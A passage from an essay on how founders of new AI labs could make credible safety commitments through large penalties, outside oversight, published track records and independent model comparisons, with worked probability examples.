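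A promise also needs a penalty for breaking it. MacAskill recommends that people who fear a lucrative career will corrupt them announce their intentions publicly, so that changing their minds would be embarrassing, or sign a legally binding deed. The AI labs have mostly relied on embarrassment, and several have changed their minds anyway. Founders could instead place shares in a trust that gives them away if an outside body finds that the lab broke its rule. The penalty has to be large. If a lab would gain $10 billion by breaking the rule and has a 50 per cent chance of getting away with it, the penalty must be more than $20 billion to deter it.

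These commitments would deter a founder who secretly expected to break them, but not an overconfident one, who would sign because he expected to keep them. So someone outside the lab needs the power to stop it whatever the founder believes, and the founder should publish evidence of how much less risk the new lab would run than its competitors.

A new lab has no models to compare with its competitors' models, but its founders have a record. They could publish decisions from their previous jobs in which they argued for delay, and leave former colleagues free to dispute the account. They could also state in advance how much they expect to speed up other labs, since the benefit of being more careful than those labs has to outweigh that effect. Before training a frontier model, they could build a smaller one and let independent testers compare it with competitors' models of similar ability.

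Such a comparison could distinguish among the ten confident groups. Suppose a group that really is more careful has an 80 per cent chance of passing, while one that only thinks it is has a 20 per cent chance. An outsider who initially gave a group a 30 per cent chance of being right should raise that to about 63 per cent if the group passes and lower it to about 10 per cent if it fails.
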